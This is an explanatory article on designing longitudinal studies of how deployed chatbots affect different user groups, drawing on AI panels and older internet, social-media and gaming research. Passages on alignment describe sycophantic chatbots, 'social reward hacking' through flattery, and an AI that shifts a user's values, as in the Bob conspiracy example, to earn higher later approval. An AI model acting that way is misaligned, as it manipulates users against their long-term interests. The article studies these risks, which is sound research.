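# Designing longitudinal studies of how deployed AI affects different user groups

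## Following the same people over time

A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once so that researchers can see how each person changes. Medical researchers and social scientists have relied on this method for decades. Britain's oldest active birth study began with 5,362 babies born in 1946 and had measured them 24 more times by 2019 (Lugtig and Smith, *The choice between a panel and cohort study design*, 2019).

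Researchers now apply the method to deployed AI, meaning systems the public already uses, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some effects of a chatbot take time to appear, and a single test session mostly captures first impressions. In *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that the novelty later wears off, people learn the tool and put it to uses its designers never planned, and some abandon it. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give a more worrying example in *Long-term Measurements*. A user who shows signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the subject, but the same ten remarks spread over ten weekly conversations may mean the user is in trouble. Finding out whether an AI system still serves every group of its users after a year therefore requires evidence collected throughout that year.

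### Panels, cross-sections and cohorts

Researchers call a set of people they measure repeatedly a *panel*, and each round of measurement a *wave*. A panel may have two waves or dozens. Confusingly, polling firms such as YouGov also use "panel" to mean a pool of people willing to answer surveys. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, distinguish the two meanings, since a firm may use its pool for a survey that each person answers only once.

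The main alternative is a *repeated cross-section*, in which researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time. Campaign tracking polls, for example, show how opinion in the whole electorate moves, but not which voters moved. These polls typically find about 5% of American voters undecided at any moment, and panels show that it is not always the same 5%. Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, describe this as the difference between net and gross change. If 100 people lose their jobs while 100 others find one, net change is zero and gross change is 200, and a repeated cross-section can measure only the net change.

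Surveying a new sample each time has one clear advantage over following the same people, which is that each sample can include newcomers. This matters a great deal for a young product. OpenAI estimated that as many as 80% of ChatGPT's users were male in its first few weeks. By June 2025, slightly more users had typically female names than typically male ones, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). A panel recruited in those first weeks and never topped up would no longer represent ChatGPT's users. Panel studies deal with this by adding new participants, called a *refreshment sample*, at later waves. In *Why Panel Surveys?* (2016), Pforr and Schröder advise against using a panel to measure only the trend in a population.

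A *cohort* is a set of people who share a starting point. In most social research that is a year of birth; for an AI product it could be the month of signing up. A cohort study follows one such set and normally adds nobody. Lugtig and Smith explain that researchers cannot use a single cohort to separate the effects of its members' shared origin from the effects of time. Suppose researchers follow everyone who signed up for a chatbot in March, and satisfaction drops in September. People may tire of the chatbot after six months, or the company may have released a worse model in September. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following several sign-up cohorts. If the worse model caused the drop, satisfaction among people who joined in June should also fall in September, whereas if people tire after six months, it should not fall until December.

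### Watching users and assigning them

Everything so far concerns whom to measure and when. A separate choice is whether the researchers control who uses the AI.

In an observational panel, researchers follow people who choose for themselves which product to use and how much to use it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

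A longitudinal randomised trial assigns participants to groups by chance and follows them over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to one of four conditions: a sycophantic chatbot (one that flatters and agrees), a challenging one, a neutral one, or no AI. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Because assignment was random, the groups should have differed at the start only by luck, so a later difference larger than luck would explain is evidence of the assigned chatbot's effect.

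An observational panel gives better evidence about causes than a single survey, but weaker evidence than an experiment. Pforr and Schröder illustrate this with mothers' pay. A single survey may find that women with children earn less than women without, but the two groups may have differed in ambition all along. A panel lets the researcher compare each woman's income before and after the birth, which removes the influence of anything about her that stays constant, but not of things that change. Someone who loses a job may start talking to a chatbot every evening and grow lonelier in the same month, and following that person for years will not by itself show which caused which.

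Random assignment lets researchers compare versions of a chatbot at the same point in time, but it does not mean that the assigned version caused every change between the first session and the last. *Tailored to you* (2026) tested personalised chatbots in an experiment. As the sessions went on, participants found the chatbot more competent and more useful, and felt closer to it, to a similar degree in every condition. A company that had tried only the personalised version would have seen its ratings rise and might well have credited personalisation.

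Mitchell and colleagues also note that trials typically last weeks, that scheduled sessions drive people to drop out, and that participants who know someone is logging their conversations may behave differently. An observational panel can run for years with people who use the product for their own purposes. The two designs complement each other, and a researcher can combine them by measuring a panel, assigning its members at random, and measuring them again.

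### How an average can stay at 4.0

A company might ask a product's users to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, find an average of 4.0 in both January and July, and conclude that nothing has changed.

Suppose the users form two equally large groups, A and B, that both averaged 4.0 in January. By July, group A's average has risen to 4.2 and group B's has fallen to 3.8. The overall average is still 4.0, but the product now serves group A better than group B.

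A single survey in July that recorded group membership would find the difference between 4.2 and 3.8 but could not show whether it was new. A repeated cross-section would show that the difference had opened since January, though not whether members of B had become less satisfied or different people now made up B. A panel could answer that by comparing each person's two ratings. To learn whether the product was responsible, one would want a trial that randomly assigned members of each group to use it or not.

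When users leave, the average can hide even more. In the next case, each of the original 100 users becomes 0.2 points less satisfied, but the product's average stays at 4.0.

| Users | Number | Average in January | Average in July | Still using the product in July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 80 | 4.25 | 4.05 | Yes |
| Unhappy | 20 | 3.00 | 2.80 | No, they left |
| Newcomers | 20 | – | 3.80 | Yes, they joined after January |

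The average is 4.0 both in January, when it covers the contented and unhappy users, and in July, when it covers the contented users and the newcomers. A panel that followed all 100 original users, including those who quit, would show a fall from 4.0 to 3.8. If the panel lost the users who quit, and its analysts carelessly compared the July answers of the remaining 80 with the January answers of all 100, they would report a slight improvement, from 4.0 to 4.05. The result therefore depends on whom the study keeps surveying. Among the 439 returning participants in *Living with AI Companions*, 108 had stopped using chatbots entirely, and a survey of current users would have missed them.

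New users can also shift an average when existing users change little. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Across the whole product, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while research and writing made up a larger share. Most of the change came from later joiners who brought different habits, rather than from existing users learning to ask for more. Individual users' messages became only 6–10% more complex, about a third of the increase across the whole user population. The study measured behaviour, not satisfaction, and Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that users who changed in opposite directions would cancel out in their averages, as groups A and B do above.

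### Writing the change down

To make these distinctions exact, let $Y_{igt}$ be the outcome, such as a satisfaction rating, for person $i$ in group $g$ at wave $t$.

*Within-person change* is how far someone moves from their own usual level. To calculate it, one takes the person's average over all waves, $\bar{Y}_{ig}$, and subtracts it from each answer, a step that *Manipulation of Intensive Longitudinal Data* sets out for repeated questionnaires:

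$$Y_{igt} - \bar{Y}_{ig}$$

A user who answers 5, 4 and 3 over three waves has an average of 4 and deviates from it by +1, 0 and −1. Another who answers 3, 2 and 1 has an average two points lower but the same deviations, so both users' answers fell by the same amount over the year.

A common error is to confuse differences between people with differences within one person over time. *The Hitchhiker's guide to longitudinal models* gives the example that even if stressed people take more risks than calm people, a given person may not take more risks when stressed. Likewise, heavy chatbot users might be lonelier than light users even if nobody becomes lonelier by using a chatbot more.

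The *group gap* at wave $t$ is the difference between the two groups' averages at that wave:

$$G_t = \bar{Y}_{At} - \bar{Y}_{Bt}$$

The change in the gap since the first wave is then

$$G_t - G_1 = (\bar{Y}_{At} - \bar{Y}_{A1}) - (\bar{Y}_{Bt} - \bar{Y}_{B1})$$

In the first example, the gap is 0 in January and 0.4 in July, and the change is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. The formula measures how individuals changed only if the averages at both waves include the same people. Even then, a wider gap may have causes other than the AI. To show that the AI widened it, a trial has to estimate the AI's effect within each group and establish that the two effects differ.

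Real figures show that the choice of scale matters as well. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of US adults who say they have used ChatGPT:

| Year | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 4% | 29 |
| 2024 | 43% | 6% | 37 |
| 2025 | 58% | 10% | 48 |
| 2026 | 61% | 19% | 42 |

Between 2023 and 2026, the gap between the shares of young adults and the oldest adults who had used ChatGPT grew by 13 percentage points, but young adults went from about eight times as likely as the oldest to have used it to about three times as likely. Whether the oldest adults are catching up depends on whether researchers use the difference or the ratio, so they should choose the measure before seeing the data. Researchers should be especially cautious about the narrowing in the last year because Pew Research Center changed the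 wording of its question in 2026.

### Who belongs to a user group

A *user group* is any set of users whom a study compares with others because the AI might serve them differently. A study may group people by age, which is the easiest to record, or by language, disability or income. It may also group them by vulnerability, such as a history of depression, or by their reason for using the AI, since someone who wants help with tax forms uses it very differently from someone who wants company. The labels are sometimes guesses. OpenAI's gender figures, for example, are based on whether a user's name is typically male or female.

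Users can also be grouped by how long they have used a product, but differences between these groups are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 4 points after adjusting for task, model and country. Practice may explain it, but people who got little out of Claude may also have left before six months, and Anthropic acknowledges that its data exclude them. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's most active users already differed from other users in their earliest conversations. This doesn't establish why longer-term Claude users do better, but it makes selection a serious alternative to learning as an explanation.

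People also move between groups. Workers become disabled, households move in and out of poverty, and new users who stay become long-term users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* classifies each user by the language they use in more messages than any other, so a bilingual user can change groups by writing more in their other language.

Because people can move between groups during a study, researchers must decide whether to fix group membership at the first wave or redraw the groups at each wave. Suppose a study compares lonely users with the rest, and 100 participants are lonely at the first wave. By the second, 30 of them have recovered and 30 others have become lonely. If the researchers redraw the groups, they find 100 lonely users both times and see no change. If they keep following the original 100 as a group, they see the 30 recoveries. It is usually safer to fix membership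 at the first wave and record later moves between groups as results, because the AI may have helped cause them.

### Four threats to such studies

The first threat is *attrition*, the loss of participants between waves. *Living with AI Companions* lost 743 of its 1,182 participants this way. Attrition does the most damage when the people who leave differ from those who stay. The second threat is *panel conditioning*, in which taking part in earlier waves changes what people do or how they answer. For example, a monthly question about time spent with a chatbot may prompt someone to cut down. Questions can also shift in meaning while their wording stays the same. A user who once called any fluent answer "helpful" may come to expect a correct one. Finally, the company may update the AI halfway through the study. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that such updates are often invisible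 to users but may substantially alter their relationship with the chatbot.

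## What to measure when alignment is judged over months

Before researchers can deal with these threats, they have to decide what to measure. Roughly, an AI system is *aligned* with people when it acts in line with their goals and values. This is hard to judge for a single answer and harder over several months, because someone may welcome an answer in January, regret acting on it in March, and care about different things by July.

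### Five meanings of staying aligned

A deployed AI could stay aligned with a group of users in at least five senses:

- the users approve of each answer when they receive it;
- they still endorse the answer after acting on it;
- their lives, skills and relationships go no worse than they would have gone without the AI;
- the AI respects the group's values, including where these differ from other users' values;
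- the group does not fall behind other groups.

These measures can conflict when a chatbot gives career advice. Suppose it advises 100 bookkeepers to leave their jobs and retrain as data analysts. Half have savings to live on while they retrain, and half do not. Researchers ask them to rate the advice from 1 to 5 on the day they receive it and again six months later. The researchers also compare the bookkeepers' pay with that of similar bookkeepers who never asked the chatbot.

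| Bookkeepers | Rating on the day | Rating after six months | Difference in monthly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 4.6 | 4.5 | £300 more |
| Without savings | 4.6 | 4.1 | £200 less |
| All | 4.6 | 4.3 | £50 more |

The chatbot does well on immediate approval, later endorsement and average pay. But the bookkeepers without savings had to take the first job they could find, and a gap of £500 a month has opened between the two groups. Suppose also that they had told the chatbot at the start that a steady income mattered most to them. The advice then went against their values, yet six months later they still rate it 4.1. That rating would be the same whether they had discovered that they enjoy the new work or months of encouraging conversations with the chatbot had persuaded them that money matters less than they thought.

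One trial found a gap between what people said about AI advice and what it did for them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the comparison group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, though for careers it was about 65%. People who followed the advice rated it about a point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than people who didn't. However, people who had talked about hobbies and followed a suggestion reported the same benefit, and the problem and hobby groups did not differ on a well-being score that combined ten questionnaires. The trial covered only one conversation and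 a few weeks, in which hardly anyone could have changed career.

### Asking again after the event

Developers mostly train models on immediate approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. They usually choose before anyone has acted on the answers or checked them.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built BITE, a browser extension for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that collects a second judgement later. A language model first checks whether a conversation belongs to one of nine topics on which people tend to act, such as travel, shopping, homework and careers. If it does, a pop-up prompts the user to rate the answer on a five-point scale for qualities including usefulness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness.

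BITE then compares emails the user opens in Gmail with earlier conversations on the same topic. It counts an email as related if more than half of all the different words in the two texts appear in both. Someone who asked for holiday ideas might later open a booking confirmation. When BITE finds a related email, it shows the original conversation and asks whether it influenced the user's decision and whether they would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share the user's browsing history from the time in between. Without permission, that history stays on their computer.

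Eight people, all under 35 and most of them students, used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. About 69% of what it captured concerned homework. The second ratings differed from the first as follows:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
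| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

On average, participants judged the answers less favourably on all five qualities. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. The change in clarity was not significant (p = 0.068), despite 29 falls. A test that treated these as 29 independent observations would have given a far smaller p-value, so the test presumably compared participants' averages, and a few people probably account for most of the falls.

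The interviews explain some of the changes. One participant had trusted ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues, one of whom replied that the policy no longer applied. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers on the subject. A third said the repeated survey questions had made them notice how readily the chatbot affirmed whatever they said, so the study itself seems to have changed that participant's judgement.

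BITE shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings during ordinary use, but it doesn't establish how much acting on an answer changes people's opinion of it. An email is weak evidence that someone acted on an answer. An applicant who follows a chatbot's advice and never hears back from the employer receives no email, so the method may miss some of the worst advice. Participants may also have rated answers lower because they were asked twice. A larger study could test this by asking about some conversations again after a random delay, whether or not anything had happened. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short for career decisions and that hindsight may have affected the second ratings.

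### What users cannot rate

Even well-timed ratings don't capture changes that users do not notice. Mitchell and colleagues point out that skills fade through lack of practice, so the loss doesn't show within any one session. They propose that AI researchers treat the AI as an intervention and measure its effects on people with questionnaires that behavioural scientists have already tested on large populations.

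They group these questionnaires into six families. Psychometric scales cover personality and symptoms of mental illness, while psychosocial scales cover loneliness, attachment and contact with other people. Cognitive scales measure mental effort and people's confidence in their own abilities. Value scales record moral and political beliefs and what people consider important in life. Well-being scales measure anything from simple satisfaction to a sense of purpose and growth. Utility scales ask whether a product is useful and easy to use, and they come closest to what companies already ask their customers. Researchers have also begun to write scales specifically for chatbots, including one for problematic use of ChatGPT.

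Questionnaires take time to answer, so some researchers hope to estimate what they measure from people's conversations with chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues support this but warn that a person may be depressed without ever mentioning it to a chatbot. They also note that existing scales and safety tests have a Western bias, a serious problem when comparing groups from different cultures. Asking people how competent they feel also does not measure their competence. To find out whether bookkeepers have lost skill, researchers would have to give them some accounts to check without the AI.

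Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training on immediate approval systematically favours short-term benefits over long-term ones. They call this *alignment myopia* and describe it in four areas of well-being. An AI can speed up someone's work while weakening their judgement, and its companionship can relieve loneliness while making other people seem tiresome. Emotional support may turn into dependence, and people who gain confidence from an AI may eventually stop trusting their own decisions.

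The evidence for these harms varies in quality. Denton and colleagues review other people's research, and some of the wider harms they discuss, such as damage to a society's collective memory, are still speculative. One of their stronger examples is a year-long study of cancer specialists, whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also cite research in which AI companions reduced chronic loneliness among people with a moderate number of social contacts, so the same product may help one group and harm another.

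The number of users who remain after six months can be a misleading measure of alignment. Developers of recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, moved towards measures such as retention after finding that clicks were a poor guide to users' long-term interests. But a person with an addiction also keeps coming back, and someone may keep wanting to use a chatbot they like less and less.

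Denton and colleagues doubt that panels and diary studies can fill the gap on their own. These methods scale poorly, and their results are hard to tie to particular model behaviours because many other things affect users' lives. If a panel's members grow lonelier, the cause might be the chatbot's flattery, its constant availability or a hard winter. Findings also tend to arrive after developers have built the model, and rarely affect how they train the next one.

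This is a strong objection to panels as a source of training data, since a few thousand people cannot rate millions of answers. It is a weaker objection to using panels to check a product already in use. Random assignment can also help with attribution. Researchers could give half the panel a less flattering version of the same chatbot, though this tests only a few behaviours at a time. A panel could also show which quick measures are worth collecting at scale, for instance by testing whether a second rating after two days predicts how people are doing after six months.

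### When use changes the values

The bookkeepers who lost income but still approved of the advice raise a harder problem. If using an AI changes the values by which people judge it, their later approval may be a product of its influence. Improving the AI may not remove this problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that people are more likely to trust a well-aligned model, which makes it more likely to shape their values.

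There is some evidence that people's standards can change quickly. After discussing relationships with a chatbot for five days, participants in *Tailored to you* found it more acceptable than before to seek care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. Every participant used a chatbot, so the rise alone does not show that the chatbots caused it. But participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations ended up less approving of asking chatbots for advice than those whose chatbot did not personalise its answers. Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, so the difference suggests that a chatbot's design can affect the standards people apply to it, although the comparison was exploratory.

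Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, explain why long relationships with an AI make this worse. Developers usually treat people's goals as fixed and independent of the AI. In a lasting relationship, the AI may influence what a user wants and whether they think they are getting it. *Socioaffective alignment* means aligning an AI while taking this mutual influence into account. It can fail through what they call *social reward hacking*, in which an AI uses social cues such as flattery to get longer conversations or higher ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being, which can happen without anyone intending it.

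Kirk and colleagues identify three conflicts within the user: between present wishes and future interests, between making one's own choices and being steered, and between companionship from an AI and from other people. They connect these to psychological needs for competence, autonomy and close relationships, which suggests measuring how well all three needs are met, alongside satisfaction. But their argument is theoretical, and they concede that autonomy is difficult to measure.

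Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's state of mind at step $t$, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let $r_t(\theta)$ be the score that someone in state of mind $\theta$ would give the AI's action at that step and its result. Over $H$ steps, one could judge the AI by the person's initial values, by their values at each moment, or by their final values:

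$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t(\theta_0)$$

$$U_{\text{moment}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t(\theta_t)$$

$$U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t(\theta_H)$$

In an ordinary model of an AI's decisions, the score does not depend on $\theta$, so the three sums are equal. Here the AI's actions can change $\theta$, so the best actions may depend on which sum is used.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. Showing them to him scores −100 at the first step, when he still objects, and +100 at each later step, when he believes them. After three steps the total is +100. An AI that maximises the total of his approval over time will therefore convert him if it plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over time have this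 kind of objective, and that common forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback resemble judging by final values.

**Initial values.** Judging Bob's AI by what he wanted at the start avoids giving it credit for his conversion, but it also ignores every later change of mind. If a therapy chatbot could help someone question unhealthy patterns of thought they began with, this standard favours a chatbot that encourages those patterns instead. It can also favour influence that the person will come to resent. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

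A study can judge an AI by the values its users hold after months of using it. The best argument for trusting their later judgement over their first is that people learn from experience. A bookkeeper who has worked as an analyst for six months knows things about the job that she could not have known before. But a user whose values the AI had changed in its own favour would also say that he had learned something, so an AI scores better on this measure the more successfully it changes people's values in this way.

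**Informed reflection.** A third answer is to ask what people would want if they had the relevant facts and time to think. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this works when someone has stable underlying preferences and is merely mistaken about how to satisfy them, but not when their informed preferences change. Researchers then have to decide which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that this depends on why people changed their minds, which two ratings six months apart do not reveal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes drawing on people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how their own preferences change. Researchers could ask about these before someone starts using an AI, since the AI may also influence answers given afterwards.

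Outcomes such as pay, exam results and scores on skill tests do not depend on whether a chatbot has won a user over, but someone has to choose which outcomes count. A researcher who looks only at pay will record a loss for a bookkeeper who gladly accepted less money for shorter hours. Denton and colleagues recognise that overriding people's preferences for the sake of their welfare risks paternalism, especially since cultures differ on what a good life is. Well-being questionnaires avoid some of this by letting people judge for themselves, but the standards people judge by can change over the course of a study.

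Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the AI should aim for and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious definition, an AI's behaviour is acceptable only if the person would prefer it to having no AI, whatever values they might come to hold. In Bob's case, this leaves the AI with nothing to do.

One useful test is to record people's values before they start using an AI, then later score the results by both their old values and their new ones. Bookkeepers who wanted higher pay from the start and got it have done well by both. Those who originally wanted a steady income and lost it have done well only by their new values, and researchers should report that disagreement instead of averaging the two scores. A comparison group without the AI would show how far people's values would have shifted anyway.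 In a panel of existing users, the first wave comes too late to record their original values.

### Outcomes, instruments and waiting times

The timing of measurements can change a study's result. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, participants assigned to discuss a personal problem had lower well-being immediately after their conversations than those who talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The period a questionnaire covers also matters. The WHO-5 well-being index and the short depression and anxiety questionnaires PHQ-2 and GAD-2 all cover the previous two weeks, so measurements taken less than two weeks apart partly cover the same days.

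The waiting times below draw on the studies described so far where possible. Those for jobs, friendships, dependence and basic values are estimates.

| Type of outcome | Instruments | Time needed to show change |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Ratings of usefulness, clarity, accuracy and trust | None |
| Endorsement after acting | The same ratings again, with a question about whether the user followed the advice | Days for homework or shopping, weeks for everyday personal advice, at least six months for a new job |
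| Well-being | WHO-5, PHQ-2, GAD-2 | Minutes for mood, weeks to months for lasting change |
| Relationships | UCLA Loneliness Scale, comfort with asking friends for advice, time spent with other people | Days to weeks for attitudes, months for friendships |
| Dependence | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, failed attempts to cut down | Weeks to months |
| Skills | Tests taken without AI | Months to a year |
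| Values | Schwartz's questionnaires on basic human values, questions about what is acceptable to ask of an AI | Days for views about AI, probably a year or more for basic values |
| Work and education | Pay, employment and exam records | Six months to several years |
| Group gap | Any of the above, compared between groups | As long as the outcome itself, with a larger sample |

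## Long studies of the internet, social media and video games

Most of the AI studies described so far lasted weeks or months. Researchers have studied earlier technologies for far longer, and they ran into many of the problems that now arise in AI panels. In the best-known case, most of the original result disappeared in a longer follow-up.

### Families in Pittsburgh go online

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and internet access to 93 Pittsburgh families in a project called HomeNet. Software recorded the hours each person spent online, their email and the websites they visited. Participants filled in questionnaires before they started and again in May 1997.

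*Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people from 73 households. Those who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed, and talked less with their families. The researchers called this a paradox because participants used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does people good. Newspapers treated the harm as established, under headlines such as "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace".

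The team surveyed the families again in February 1998, two to three years after they had first gone online. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, a chapter adapted from their article *Internet Paradox Revisited*, compare the two sets of results:

| Outcome | With more internet use, first 12–18 months | With more internet use, over 2–3 years |
|---|---|---|
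| Number of friends nearby and far away | Fell | No overall effect |
| Communication with family | Fell | No overall effect |
| Stress | Rose | Rose |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |

Had the researchers stopped in 1997, *Internet paradox* might still be the standard evidence that going online makes people lonely.

### Why the harm faded

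Kiesler and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the internet improved. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so participants could reach more of the people they knew, and services such as instant messaging spread. But the participants had also had more practice, and the researchers acknowledge that following a single sample cannot separate the two explanations. The March sign-up cohort has the same problem. A second set of families who first went online in 1998 would have helped to separate them.

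Another possibility is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The Pittsburgh families began with more friends and closer ties than most Americans, so these would probably have declined somewhat whatever the families did online. That alone would not explain why heavier users declined more. But if the heavier users happened to be having a worse month in May 1997, the internet would seem to have harmed them at that survey, and they would seem to have recovered by the next. This is roughly what happened with depression. With only 169 people and several outcomes, such a coincidence is hard to rule out.

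Much of the criticism at the time concerned HomeNet's questionnaires and unrepresentative sample, though critics also objected that it had no control group. Columbia University's *Online blues?* reports several of their objections, including the joke that living in Pittsburgh might simply get more depressing, which should affect light and heavy users alike. A better objection was that many participants were teenagers. *Trajectories of adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) examined British and German data on 37,076 people aged 10 to 24 and found that life satisfaction falls in almost everyone during adolescence, more steeply than at any point in adulthood. If the teenagers in HomeNet were also the heaviest users, growing up could have looked like an effect of the internet. Any panel of young AI users will face the same difficulty unless it includes similar young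 people who use AI less or not at all.

The HomeNet team tried to do better with a new panel of 446 people from households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They offered half the computer buyers free internet access and gave the other half $225. Within six months, 84% of the households not offered free access had got online anyway, compared with 94% of those that were. The researchers abandoned the experiment, combined the groups and compared people by how much they said they used the internet.

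This time Kiesler and colleagues found mostly favourable results. For each standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread around their average) of extra internet use, positive feelings rose by 0.14 standard deviations and face-to-face contact with friends and family by 0.09. Stress also rose, and heavier users came to know slightly less about Pittsburgh. The benefits went mainly to outgoing people. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier. The researchers tested this difference directly and found it statistically significant, though they tested many such differences.

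The first panel's recovery by early 1998 and the second panel's mostly favourable results over the following year both fit the idea that the internet had become a better place to spend time. The HomeNetToo project suggests that it had not improved equally for everyone. Its researchers gave computers and internet access to 117 adults in a low-income community in the American Midwest, recorded their use for 16 months and surveyed them five times. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* reports that internet use had no effect on their well-being or social lives. Participants averaged 43 minutes a day online but sent only about three emails a week, probably because few of their friends and relatives had internet access. But the study was too small to rule out an effect. As a rough guide, a study of 117 people will more often than not miss a correlation weaker than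 about 0.18, and every effect on well-being in the panel of computer and television buyers was smaller than that.

### Teenagers and social media

By the 2010s the worry had moved to teenagers and social media, and researchers had much larger panels. In *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) used eight yearly waves of Understanding Society, a survey that follows British households. A total of 12,672 people aged 10 to 15 took part between 2009 and 2016. They reported how many hours they spent on social websites on a normal school day and rated their satisfaction with six aspects of life, such as friends and appearance.

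Researchers can analyse data like these in many defensible ways, and may be tempted to publish only the analysis with the most striking result. Orben and colleagues ran 2,268 analyses and reported the full range of results. They used a statistical model that separates changes in each teenager over time from lasting differences between teenagers.

Teenagers who used social media more were somewhat less satisfied than those who used it less. The median correlation was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in satisfaction. The changes within each teenager were even smaller. When a teenager's use was one standard deviation above their own usual level, their satisfaction a year later was 0.05 standard deviations below its usual level. A standard deviation here is the typical size of one person's swings. If a girl's satisfaction typically moves about one point either side of her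 average on a seven-point scale, an increase in use of that size would predict a drop of 0.05 points a year later.

In the analyses that Orben and colleagues considered best, heavier social media use predicted slightly lower satisfaction among girls in every area except appearance, but in only two cases among boys. They warn against concluding that social media harms girls but not boys, because the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not establish a difference between them.

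They also doubt that a year is the right interval between waves, since social media could make someone feel worse for two weeks and the effect could pass before the next wave. The question asked about sites "like Bebo, Facebook, Myspace", a list that was out of date by 2016.

### Play records from game companies

Studies like these depend on people's own estimates of their use, which are often inaccurate. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute therefore persuaded game companies to share records of how long people played.

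In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) matched such records to a single survey of people who played *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* or *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*. People who played more felt slightly better. But about 0.2% of invited *Plants vs. Zombies* players and under 2% of invited *Animal Crossing* players completed the survey, and happy players may have been more willing to answer. A single survey also could not show whether playing improved people's mood or a good mood led them to play.

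*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 38,935 players of seven games up to three times, two weeks apart. An extra hour of play per day predicted a rise of 0.03 points in mood on a 13-point scale (plausible range −0.09 to 0.16) and a fall of 0.04 points in life satisfaction on an 11-point scale (plausible range −0.15 to 0.09). Judging by research on a similar questionnaire, people notice a change in mood only when it reaches about 0.26 points. Vuorre and colleagues calculate that the average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice any difference.

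That calculation uses only the central estimate. At the ends of the range, if each extra hour has the same effect, five extra hours a day could lower mood by 0.45 points or raise it by 0.8, and people would notice either change. So the study gives good evidence that one more hour makes no noticeable difference to the average player, but much weaker evidence about someone who loses control of their playing.

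The study also lost people quickly. Only 38% of those who answered the first survey answered the second, and 29% answered the third. Those who left were younger and less satisfied with life. More play appeared to improve mood when Vuorre and colleagues assumed that the missing players felt worse than their records suggested, and to harm it when they assumed that those players felt better.

Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, used a stricter standard. People tend to notice a change of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and American adults have roughly five hours of leisure a day. An effect smaller than 0.06 points per hour (0.3 ÷ 5) is therefore too small for most people to notice, even if they spend all their free time playing. They fixed this threshold before analysing the data, and anyone planning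 to report that a product does no harm should do the same.

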